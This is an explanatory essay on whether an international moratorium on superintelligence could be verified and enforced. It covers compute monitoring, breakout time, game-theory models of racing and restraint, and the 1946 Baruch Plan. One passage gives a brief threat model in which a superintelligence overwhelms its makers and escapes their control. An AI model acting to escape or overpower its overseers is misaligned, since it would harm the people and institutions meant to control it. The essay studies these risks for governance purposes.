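# Could an international moratorium on superintelligence be enforced? Verification, punishment and military competition

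## What a moratorium would halt, and who could enforce it

A proposed moratorium on superintelligence would halt international development of AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. It would last until stated conditions were met. Its supporters fear that people could not control such a system and might not survive the attempt. No state has adopted a moratorium, although legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence in September 2026. A halt in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so the more detailed proposals involve a treaty. The treaty would have to bind military rivals without a world government to enforce it.

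Nobody has built a superintelligence, and definitions of it differ slightly. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes this from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. Superintelligence would be more capable than AGI, and nobody knows how much training either would take.

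Because of this uncertainty, a moratorium on superintelligence would have to stop development before superintelligence itself is within reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes stopping before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, since such a system might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who openly argue for a halt. Their plan would leave today's models in use, along with specialised applications such as self-driving cars.

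### A prohibition with conditions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, released the Statement on 22 October 2025. More than 70,000 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the retired US admiral Mike Mullen. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

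Signatories disagree about what to call the proposed prohibition. In a comment in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, in Asia Times, called it a demand for a global ban rather than a temporary pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covers it under the heading of a moratorium. "Moratorium" fits best, because the prohibition includes conditions for ending it, which a permanent ban would not. Even Aguirre, who wants to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence, accepts that humanity may choose to build more powerful systems later, once it knows how to do so safely.

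A national pause stops only one country's developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of an AI pause, Gan (2026) describes a scenario in which catching up takes longer. A follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops, because much of the follower's progress has come from learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

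Slowing development is a weaker measure still. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, both favoured slower development at the 2026 World Economic Forum but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Finke also points out that limiting the computing power used for training would not stop progress by itself, because developers would continue to improve their data and algorithms. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, which they say is normally a bad idea.

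The Statement contains no procedure for deciding when scientists agree, and no penalty for a state that goes ahead anyway. Treaty drafters would have to supply both. Finke expects conditions for ending a halt that reflect the real danger, such as expert confidence in safety methods, to be harder to check than a fixed expiry date. He recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions to the parties. If they could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. This would give a government that had lost patience with the halt an obvious opportunity to leave.

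### What inspectors could watch

Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running the network on large amounts of text, images and other data, scoring how well it performs, and having a program adjust the weights slightly to improve the score. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Aguirre estimated in early 2025 that models such as those in the GPT series had each taken 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, the same work would take about a billion years. The total number of operations used to train a model is called its training compute, and most proposals for a halt use it to set their limits.

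Computation on this scale takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make, and the data centres that house them consume a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips through the supply chain and look for unexplained power use. It is harder to tell what a chip is doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or run an existing one. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to tell the difference.

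The same authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI. Because this group is small, interviews and whistleblower programmes might expose a secret project that satellites had missed.

A moratorium's weak point is software progress, which reduces the number of operations needed for a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite research estimating that this number falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall more than 200-fold in five years. A forbidden project could then fit into a much smaller and less conspicuous facility, and in time perhaps run on ordinary consumer computers.

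In a July 2026 paper, Finke estimates that the best American models are around seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The paper also gives 12 months as the shortest planned construction time for a frontier data centre of about one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The quickest completed frontier facility of any size took around four months. A state that already has the chips could therefore build a working data centre in less time than it takes to negotiate most treaties.

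### Agreements without a world government

A government can outlaw an activity and send the police to a company that continues it. States have no such authority above them. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has signed the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons.

States can also leave a treaty. Arms treaties commonly let a party withdraw, after a few months' notice, if it judges that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, did not require a reason. After a minimum term, any party could end it with two years' notice, as Japan eventually did.

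Leaving out the exit clause would only partly solve this. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state, in narrow circumstances, to withdraw if the situation that led it to sign has fundamentally changed. Finke thinks a likely example would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had. He prefers an explicit exit clause with four months' notice, so that members could respond to such an outsider before it overtook them.

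The United Nations Security Council is the nearest thing to a global enforcer. It can order sanctions or authorise force against a state that threatens international peace. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision, including one aimed at itself. The Council could still act against a smaller state if none of the five vetoed it. But if the United States or China, which have the most advanced AI, broke a moratorium or shielded a government that did, other states would have to enforce it themselves.

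World government is one conceivable remedy, and Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, introduced a broader idea that includes it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A democratic or despotic world state would qualify, and Bostrom argues that a moral code could too. If enough people follow the code and favour others who follow it, and they can monitor and enforce compliance, outsiders have an interest in adopting it, and it may spread until everyone follows it. If the code is detailed enough, it coordinates behaviour across the world as a single agency would, although nobody is in charge.

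Bostrom lists avoiding dangerous arms races among the advantages of a singleton, but he also warns that a bad singleton would have no rivals left to correct or replace it. A moratorium would require far less than a singleton, since it would cover one technology and leave states independent in everything else. Like a singleton, though, it would work only if its members could monitor one another and enforce the rule.

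### Detection, response and breakout time

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Enforcement is what states do to a party that breaks the agreement or to a state that stays outside it, from sanctions to force. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check on AI projects, concludes that many methods have gaps when used alone but could form an effective system together, provided that work on the slowest ones begins well before a crisis. Even good verification would not stop a government that built superintelligence in the open. Scher and colleagues turn to export controls and economic sanctions for that case, followed if necessary by other means of disrupting the project.

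Enforcers have to detect a violation and respond to it within the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to get from the permitted level to the forbidden capability. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it usually means the time a country needs to produce enough material for one bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), the 2015 nuclear deal extended Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about twelve, and the deal's supporters valued the extra months as time to respond. The association cautions that breakout time measures a country's technical capacity, not its intentions. It also excludes the time needed to turn the material into a usable weapon.

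For AI, the existing stock of chips keeps breakout time short. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to preserve the use of current AI, and rely instead on strong verification and the will to enforce.

Gan expresses the timing problem as an inequality. If D is the delay before a cheater's rival detects the breach, L the further delay before the rival resumes its own development, and T the time the cheater needs to reach the level at which that rival stopped, then the rival keeps its lead only if

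D + L < T.

In his scenario, T shrinks while everyone complies, because computing capacity continues to grow even though the models do not improve. It starts at 12 months and drops to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to catch a cheater would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. These numbers depend on assumed inputs. Gan also notes that catching up with the leader may not be decisive. In the same scenario, a leader that observes the full three-year pause is overtaken during it but still reaches the final stage of development first after restarting.

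The rule in this model is self-enforcing. A state that discovers a breach punishes it by going back to developing AI, so no outside authority is needed. Gan's example assigns a value of 2.5 to mutual restraint, 3.2 to a breakout that goes unanswered and 1.0 to an open race. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the advantage of cheating, which is then worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as compliance. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. The penalty is also a return to the race that the moratorium exists to prevent, which would not reassure anyone who believes that the race ends in catastrophe.

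The proposals for AI can be compared with earlier attempts to limit weapons on three points: whether the rivals wanted the limit more than the weapon, whether they could detect cheating before it gave the cheater an advantage, and whether anyone was able and willing to punish it. Inspectors and sanctions can help detect and punish cheating, but they cannot make rivals want a limit. Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

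## The argument that fear of a rival's weapons would defeat a ban

A government could believe that superintelligence is dangerous and still refuse a moratorium because it fears what a rival might build in secret. If the rival built far better weapons, a government that had kept the agreement would have nothing to match them. Several writers have concluded from this that no ban could hold. They began making this argument long before anyone trained a large AI model, and some of their assumptions about AI research now seem wrong.

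### Early versions, 1993 to 2015

The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) made this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought work towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was deeply afraid of it, because advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

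This is a good argument against a law in a single country. A treaty that covered every state able to build superintelligence would leave no "someone else" unless a member cheated. When Vinge asked whether people could avoid the Singularity, he did not discuss cheating or how states might detect it. He did expect competition to affect safety, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, and competitors would prefer a more capable machine without them.

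Seven years later Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, proposed the kind of ban that Vinge had thought hopeless. In WIRED's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he called for the "relinquishment" of the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent machines that might replace humanity. He feared an arms race over these technologies and expected it to be very hard to stop once it began. But he said the work was being driven by habit, desire, the economic system and a competitive need to know, rather than by a wartime enemy, as the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb had been.

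Joy thought inspection was difficult but possible, and that it became harder the more forbidden work resembled legitimate work. Nuclear weapons had been easier to inspect because their military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and instruments could detect tests and radioactivity. For the newer technologies he wanted a system like the one for biological weapons, but far larger, with new protection for companies' secrets. Scientists would take an ethical oath and have to report violations. The Register (2000) thought this not very practical. The biological weapons system was also an odd model, since the 1972 convention has no inspectorate.

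His stronger point came from the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Inventing such weapons would take enormous effort, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States would be safer if it never invented them. By this reasoning, a state can want a limit for its own safety even if it doesn't trust its rivals.

Joy's critics, including the philosopher Max More in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called relinquishment unrealistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

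In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that military rivalry was the main obstacle to a ban. The number of American Predator drones in use had grown from 10 in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007, and he predicted that robots might do most of the fighting in wars 20 or 25 years later. Because military power depended so heavily on computing, he argued, nobody could regulate AI research without strengthening the worst governments in the world. He thought the only realistic alternative to one country giving up AI alone was a global agreement, which he expected to fail for the same reasons as nuclear disarmament. Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it is to talk a government out of weapons that bring it power and prestige.

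McGinnis thought inspection would be even harder than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb involves relatively few technologies and a large industrial plant, whereas researchers might reach human-level AI by many routes and could work on it in a college or even a garage. He called verifying a ban a "nonstarter", even if the ban covered only AI weapons. He also dismissed Joy's oath, because many scientists would refuse to take it, many governments would not let them keep it, and nobody could predict which discoveries would matter. He preferred public funding for "friendly AI", which would not decide on its own to harm people, alongside continued American work on robotic weapons.

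*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a broader survey of proposals for reducing the risks of AGI, also notes that the first country to develop AGI could gain an immense economic and military advantage, so a limit on research might encourage other countries to hurry. It cites the economist James Miller's view that secret development would be easy enough to tempt most states into breaking a treaty. The researcher Carl Shulman, also cited in the survey, argued instead that AGI would be so destabilising that world leaders might cooperate more than usual. He also suggested using machines as inspectors. If they could report only violations, states could let them into secret sites without revealing the secrets.

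Sotala and Yampolskiy support regulation in general because they regard an arms race as one of the worst possible outcomes. They reject relinquishment, arguing that nobody has ever permanently given up a comparable general-purpose technology. It isn't obvious whether they would treat a moratorium as regulation or relinquishment. Under relinquishment, they discuss a ban that would last until society had solved certain problems. Under regulation, they discuss a treaty that could suspend research whenever experts became worried. Their historical objection is to permanent abandonment, which a moratorium does not require.

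### The premises

Put together from these texts, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI gives a state superior autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.
2. A state without such weapons is at the mercy of a rival that has them.
3. States cannot reliably see one another cheating.
4. Nobody can compel a powerful state to comply.
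5. States will therefore refuse a ban on superintelligence, or join it and cheat.

Superior autonomous weapons do not obviously require superintelligence. McGinnis himself granted that computer-driven weapons need not involve AI capable of displacing humanity. An open letter quoted in Common Dreams' *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us Revisited* (2015) warned that AI weapons would become cheap and ubiquitous because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or rare materials. A drone that hunts tanks can fly and recognise a tank without outperforming people at nearly every cognitive task, and armed forces already use weapons with some autonomy. If a moratorium allowed specialised systems, a government that feared enemy drones could sign it and keep building its own.

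The argument counts against a moratorium only if superintelligence would produce weapons, or ways of using them, that no specialised system could match. That may well be true of a machine that could do military research and plan operations better than any human staff. But then the fear is of superintelligence in general, and autonomous weapons are only one form the threat could take.

A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough for one state to defeat or disarm all its rivals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) name two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to give a state this advantage. It would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability, since other states could match a gradual improvement or intervene before it was complete. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten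 to retaliate.

Better drones would not give a country a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, which could still fire missiles from submarines after losing control of its airspace. Superintelligence would need to find and disable nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons, or stop them in flight, and nobody knows whether it could. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage.

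A smaller advantage would still worry military planners. A state that expects to lose a conventional war has reason to arm, and its rivals cannot be sure that it is arming only to defend itself. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and prompt them to arm too. McGinnis counts American superiority in robotic weapons as a benefit because he thinks the United States is, on the whole, the best enforcer of peaceful rules of conduct. A government that disagreed would see a reason to build its own. So the first two premises can explain an arms race even if no decisive advantage is available, but without one, refusing a moratorium on superintelligence looks less like a matter of survival.

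The claim about cheating has changed most since 2010. Training a leading AI model now requires large facilities, and Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres. Rivals could observe these with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services (known as national technical means). Outside auditors and controls built into chips could supplement this surveillance. But Katzke and Futerman concede that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced its scale. Enough years of software progress could make McGinnis's picture of small, hidden projects accurate.

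Inspection also poses a political problem. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare, even though arms are expensive, because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to endanger the state that admits the inspectors. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and which are integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Verifying compliance then requires giving inspectors more access, which exposes more secrets.

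AI in general fits that description, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They think superintelligence is different, because its development would stand out from most civilian AI and nobody depends on it yet. This seems too optimistic. A moratorium would have to apply earlier, to the work that could lead to superintelligence, and that work is already part of the economy. Companies developing the most capable models also sell them, and train and run them on the same kinds of chips.

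Nobody can compel the United States or China to comply, but a state may still keep an agreement if breaking it would leave it worse off. The conclusion that states will refuse or cheat follows only if each of them gains by building superintelligence whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Both players prefer joint restraint to a race, but each does better by defecting, whether the other cooperates or defects. Trust cannot solve the problem, because even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would gain by cheating.

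### Why a race might defeat itself

Joy argued that inventing biological weapons would endanger the inventor. Katzke and Futerman make a similar case about superintelligence, aimed at people who want an American Manhattan Project to build advanced AI before China does. They take no position on whether superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive advantage, but assume for the sake of argument that it would, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous for the states that take part.

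The most immediate danger is war. If superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have to treat the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, by cyberattack or with conventional weapons, perhaps calculating that a limited strike would not bring full nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

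- Its rivals could be unaware of what superintelligence means, but then it would not need to race them.
- It could hide the project, which would be very hard on that scale.
- Its rivals could believe that they were likely enough to win, which implies a close race with no time to spare for safety.

Tight security would not remove the danger. If rivals can steal the model's weights, they can keep pace and the project gains little, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack. The paper also cites a war game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which players who had fallen behind regularly entered direct military conflict. Players in a game risk much less than governments do, so the result shows that this reasoning comes naturally to people in that position, but it is weak evidence of how likely a real war would be.

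A state that avoided war could still lose control of the superintelligence it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage should take this risk more seriously than someone who does not, though they don't estimate its probability. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of great powers could also overwhelm its makers. And since a decisive advantage requires a very rapid leap in capability, developers would have little time to find out whether their methods of control still worked. Competition would increase the risk by shifting people and money from work on control to work on capability.

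Even a system that obeyed its operators could destroy the political order of the country that built it. The few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A fast, secret project would also leave little room for democratic oversight. The argument is mainly about the United States, where it weakens the claim that a race would protect liberal democracy. It has less force for an autocrat who expects to control the system personally and might see the extra power as a reason to build it.

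Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each prefers to stay only if he expects the other to stay. Likewise, each state would prefer restraint if it were confident of the other's restraint, but would build superintelligence if it expected the other to build it. Joint restraint and a race are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone.

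They illustrate this with a small table of payoffs. Mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each state and mutual defection 1. If only one state defects, one gets 2 and the other 0. The printed table gives the 2 to the state that cooperates, but their description of the game works only if it goes to the defector. With that correction, and with *p* as the probability that the rival cooperates, a state should cooperate if

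10*p* ≥ 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be at least 1/9, or about 11 percent.

This is why Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty to need little enforcement. The worse a race is compared with joint restraint, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will comply, so inspection can be far from perfect. Inspectors might mainly establish initial trust, which would grow as both sides kept the agreement. Katzke and Futerman even suggest it could be enough for each state to show that it was reliably rational, since a rational state would have no reason to cheat. They reject the idea that a treaty must include a plan for military action against violators. Once leaders understood the danger, they write, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

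That prospect is still a form of enforcement, because it depends on a rival that can detect a project and is willing to fight over it. The low threshold also depends on the chosen payoffs. Elsewhere, the authors imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. They accept that the United States would then build. With the same 10 percent risk of losing control, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would too, whereas the table required 11 percent.

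### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They measure nothing, but they show how the right choice can change with a small change in the risks.

Two states each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, each gets 60. If only one builds, it gets 100 and the other gets −50. If both build and nothing goes wrong, neither gains a lead and each gets 0. If anyone loses control of a superintelligence, both states get −1000.

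Suppose first that there is no risk of losing control. If its rival holds back, a state gets 100 by building and 60 by holding back. If its rival builds, the state gets 0 by building and −50 by holding back. Building is better in both cases, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that a lone builder has a 5 percent chance of losing control, and that the chance in a race is 6 percent because both states hurry. The average outcomes become:

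- Building alone: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1000) = 45
- Falling behind: 0.95 × (−50) + 0.05 × (−1000) = −97.5
- Racing: 0.94 × 0 + 0.06 × (−1000) = −60

| Outcome for one state | No risk | 5% risk alone, 6% in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It builds alone | 100 | 45 |
| It falls behind | −50 | −97.5 |
| Both build | 0 | −60 |

Restraint is now better against a rival that holds back, by 60 to 45. Building is still better against a rival that builds, because −60 is less bad than −97.5. The prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma. If *p* is the probability that the rival complies, restraint is the better choice when

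60*p* − 97.5(1 − *p*) ≥ 45*p* − 60(1 − *p*)

15*p* ≥ 37.5(1 − *p*)

52.5*p* ≥ 37.5

*p* ≥ 0.714.

A state should therefore hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least about 71 percent likely to comply. Both states would prefer joint restraint, but both would still race if each thought the other was only 60 percent likely to comply.

A more dangerous race would make restraint easier. If the risk in a race is *r* and the risk to a lone builder stays at 5 percent, racing is worth −1000*r* on average. This is worse than falling behind when

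−1000*r* < −97.5,

or when *r* is above 9.75 percent. Restraint is then the best choice even for a state that is certain its rival will build, because joining in would add more danger than it removed. The physicist Arthur Compton took a position of this kind about the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. As Katzke and Futerman recount, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

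Few leaders are likely to feel as sure of the danger. Suppose a government puts the risk to a lone builder at 3 percent instead of 5, and keeps the estimate for a race at 6 percent. Building alone is then worth 67, more than joint restraint, and falling behind is worth −78.5, still worse than racing, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. In this example, that happens once the risk to a lone builder falls below about 3.6 percent, and nobody can estimate the real risk that precisely.

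One government that doubted the 5 percent estimate would be enough to start a race. Its rival might accept the estimate and much prefer joint restraint, but would do best to build too if it knew the sceptic was going to. Katzke and Futerman could answer that even a government that trusts its engineers would risk war by building. The example leaves out that risk, which would lower the value of building. But a leader may also doubt that a rival would dare to attack a nuclear power, or expect to finish before the rival could attack.

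A mistaken belief about who is ahead would do similar damage. A government that overestimates its lead will expect to build superintelligence alone and have time for safety work, so it will see a low risk and a high reward. It will then find itself in a race it did not expect, with less time for safety than it planned for. Two governments could make this mistake about each other. Katzke and Futerman's argument assumes that states are rational and well informed, but a rational government can still have poor information about a foreign laboratory.

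Inspection can compensate for some of this doubt. Return to the risks of 5 and 6 percent, and suppose that each state has a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat early enough to join the race without having lost any ground. Cheating on a compliant rival is then worth 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × (−60) = −7.5. A state that complies while its rival cheats gets 0.5 × (−60) + 0.5 × (−97.5) = −78.75. The condition for restraint becomes

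60*p* − 78.75(1 − *p*) ≥ −7.5*p* − 60(1 − *p*),

and the confidence that a state needs in its rival falls from 71 percent to about 22. As in Gan's model, timely detection could also deter a government that saw no risk at all. Here it would take a chance of more than 40 percent.

This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that a treaty could hold without an outside enforcer, but it also shows that such a treaty would depend heavily on each state's ability to respond to cheating. To make the threat of a restart credible, each state would have to keep chips, staff and plans ready. Its rival could reasonably see those preparations as the first stage of cheating, and they would shorten that state's breakout time. A moratorium could therefore create its own security dilemma. If both states dismantled their chips, each would need longer to cheat, but also longer to respond if the other did.

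## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Ten months later it offered to give up its bombs and put its atomic plants under an international authority if other countries accepted the same controls. The offer is a useful precedent for a moratorium on superintelligence because it came from the country that led in the technology. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

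The United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), appeared that March and became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

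### Ownership instead of inspection

The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection and unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail. A reactor that supplies power also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If countries could run such reactors on a promise not to make weapons, inspectors would have to work out what each operator intended. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors to check people of every rank as well as the accounts and instruments.

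Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would accept work as dreary as inspection, or that any country would tolerate so many foreigners inspecting its industry. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the people they were watching, and they could hardly search for a type of factory they had never heard of. A government that suspected its neighbour of running a secret programme would have a reason to start one itself.

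Their solution was an Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do less dangerous work under licence, such as operating small research reactors. Inspectors would not need to prove what a government intended, because opening a uranium mine or starting to build a plutonium reactor would itself break the rules and serve as a "red light" to everyone else.

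This depended on some convenient facts about uranium. No other natural material could sustain a chain reaction, rich deposits were rare, and industry had little other use for it. A secret programme would also need a long series of large plants to turn ore into a bomb, and the consultants thought these would be impossible to hide. They expected the Authority to "denature" nuclear fuel so that it was unsuitable for bombs. But this is not technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the plan's lessons for AI and other technologies.

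The Authority would have had no army capable of defending a plant against the country in which it stood, so the consultants wanted to spread its plants around the world. If one country seized those on its territory, others could take over similar plants and keep up. This would have reassured countries that feared the United States, where all the large plants then were. The plan would have made cheating easier to see, but it would also have reduced breakout time. The American negotiator later estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a working plant could do it in 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

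### What Baruch added

That negotiator was Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States on the Commission. He presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His plan kept the Authority but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

His most important addition was punishment. He wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance, as immediate and certain as possible, for possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without its licence. Carnegie Endowment (2005) says this went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Their report left other countries to respond once the warning came.

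Baruch also proposed that no Security Council veto should protect a country that broke its promise not to develop or use atomic weapons. He argued that a violator might need only a year to build a bomb, which left no time for a long debate in the Council. His proposal was meant to shorten the delay between detecting a breach and responding to it, which is L in Gan's inequality.

Removing the veto would have made it easier to authorise punishing a great power, but not to carry out the punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war, and a country willing to fight would not have needed the Council's permission. But the veto was Moscow's main protection in an organisation where it could expect to be outvoted. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that summer that delegates privately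 called Baruch's clause "unrealistic".

### Who would give up what first

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded on 19 June with a draft convention that reversed the American order. Countries would first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the convention taking effect. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violators severely. The draft did not provide for inspectors, although Gromyko also suggested a committee under the Security Council to see that countries complied (the draft is in a Soviet collection of documents on the Marxists Internet Archive).

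| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them | Countries ban atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of them once controls are working | Owners destroy them within three months |
| Checking | International ownership, licensing and inspection | No inspectors in the draft; periodic inspection added in 1947 |
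| Punishment | Penalties that no veto can block | National laws, and Security Council action subject to the veto |

Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed the only atomic bombs in the world before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet government would have been responsible for prosecuting any of its own officials who broke the ban. Gromyko pointed out in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but he insisted on keeping the veto, which would have let the Soviet Union block them.

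The American plan put the risk on the Soviet Union, which would have had to admit foreign surveyors and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. The survey could also have helped the American air force choose its targets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would have conceded little early on and could have abandoned the process without losing much.

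The Acheson-Lilienthal report had set out this order before Baruch did. It made control of raw materials the Authority's first job and left open when the United States would stop making bombs. It also reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, their country would still be in a "favorable position". The US government sold the report to the public for 20 cents, so Soviet officials could read this reassurance too.

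Each plan protected the country that proposed it from holding back while its rival did not. Smaller steps, taken by both sides together, would have reduced the risk at any one time. In Moscow in December 1945, the State Department had proposed a more flexible arrangement, in which a later stage could begin before an earlier one was complete. But some steps were irreversible. A country could restart a bomb factory but could not take back technical knowledge or a map of its mines once it had shared them. Acheson's committee estimated that the first American disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year programme by as much as a year.

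The Soviet position shifted slightly. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the delegation warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies. By June 1947 the Soviet Union was proposing regular inspections of mines and plants, and special inspections where there were grounds for suspicion. But governments would still have owned the plants, an arrangement the American consultants had judged impossible to police. In March 1947 Gromyko had also insisted that the bombs be destroyed before anyone signed a treaty on controls, according to *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a New Zealand news report from the time on Papers Past.

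### The vote and the Soviet bomb

While the Commission was meeting, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, on 1 and 25 July 1946, to test their effect on warships. The tests were consistent with Baruch's plan, which allowed the United States to go on making bombs until controls were working. But they gave the Soviet Union an obvious reason to doubt that the Americans were preparing to give up their bombs.

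At the end of December the Commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use the veto that Baruch had wanted to restrict. Gromyko told the Council in 1947 that the proposals were one-sided and were meant to give one country a monopoly. Discussion continued into 1948, but OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, describes the plan as a "dead letter" by early 1947.

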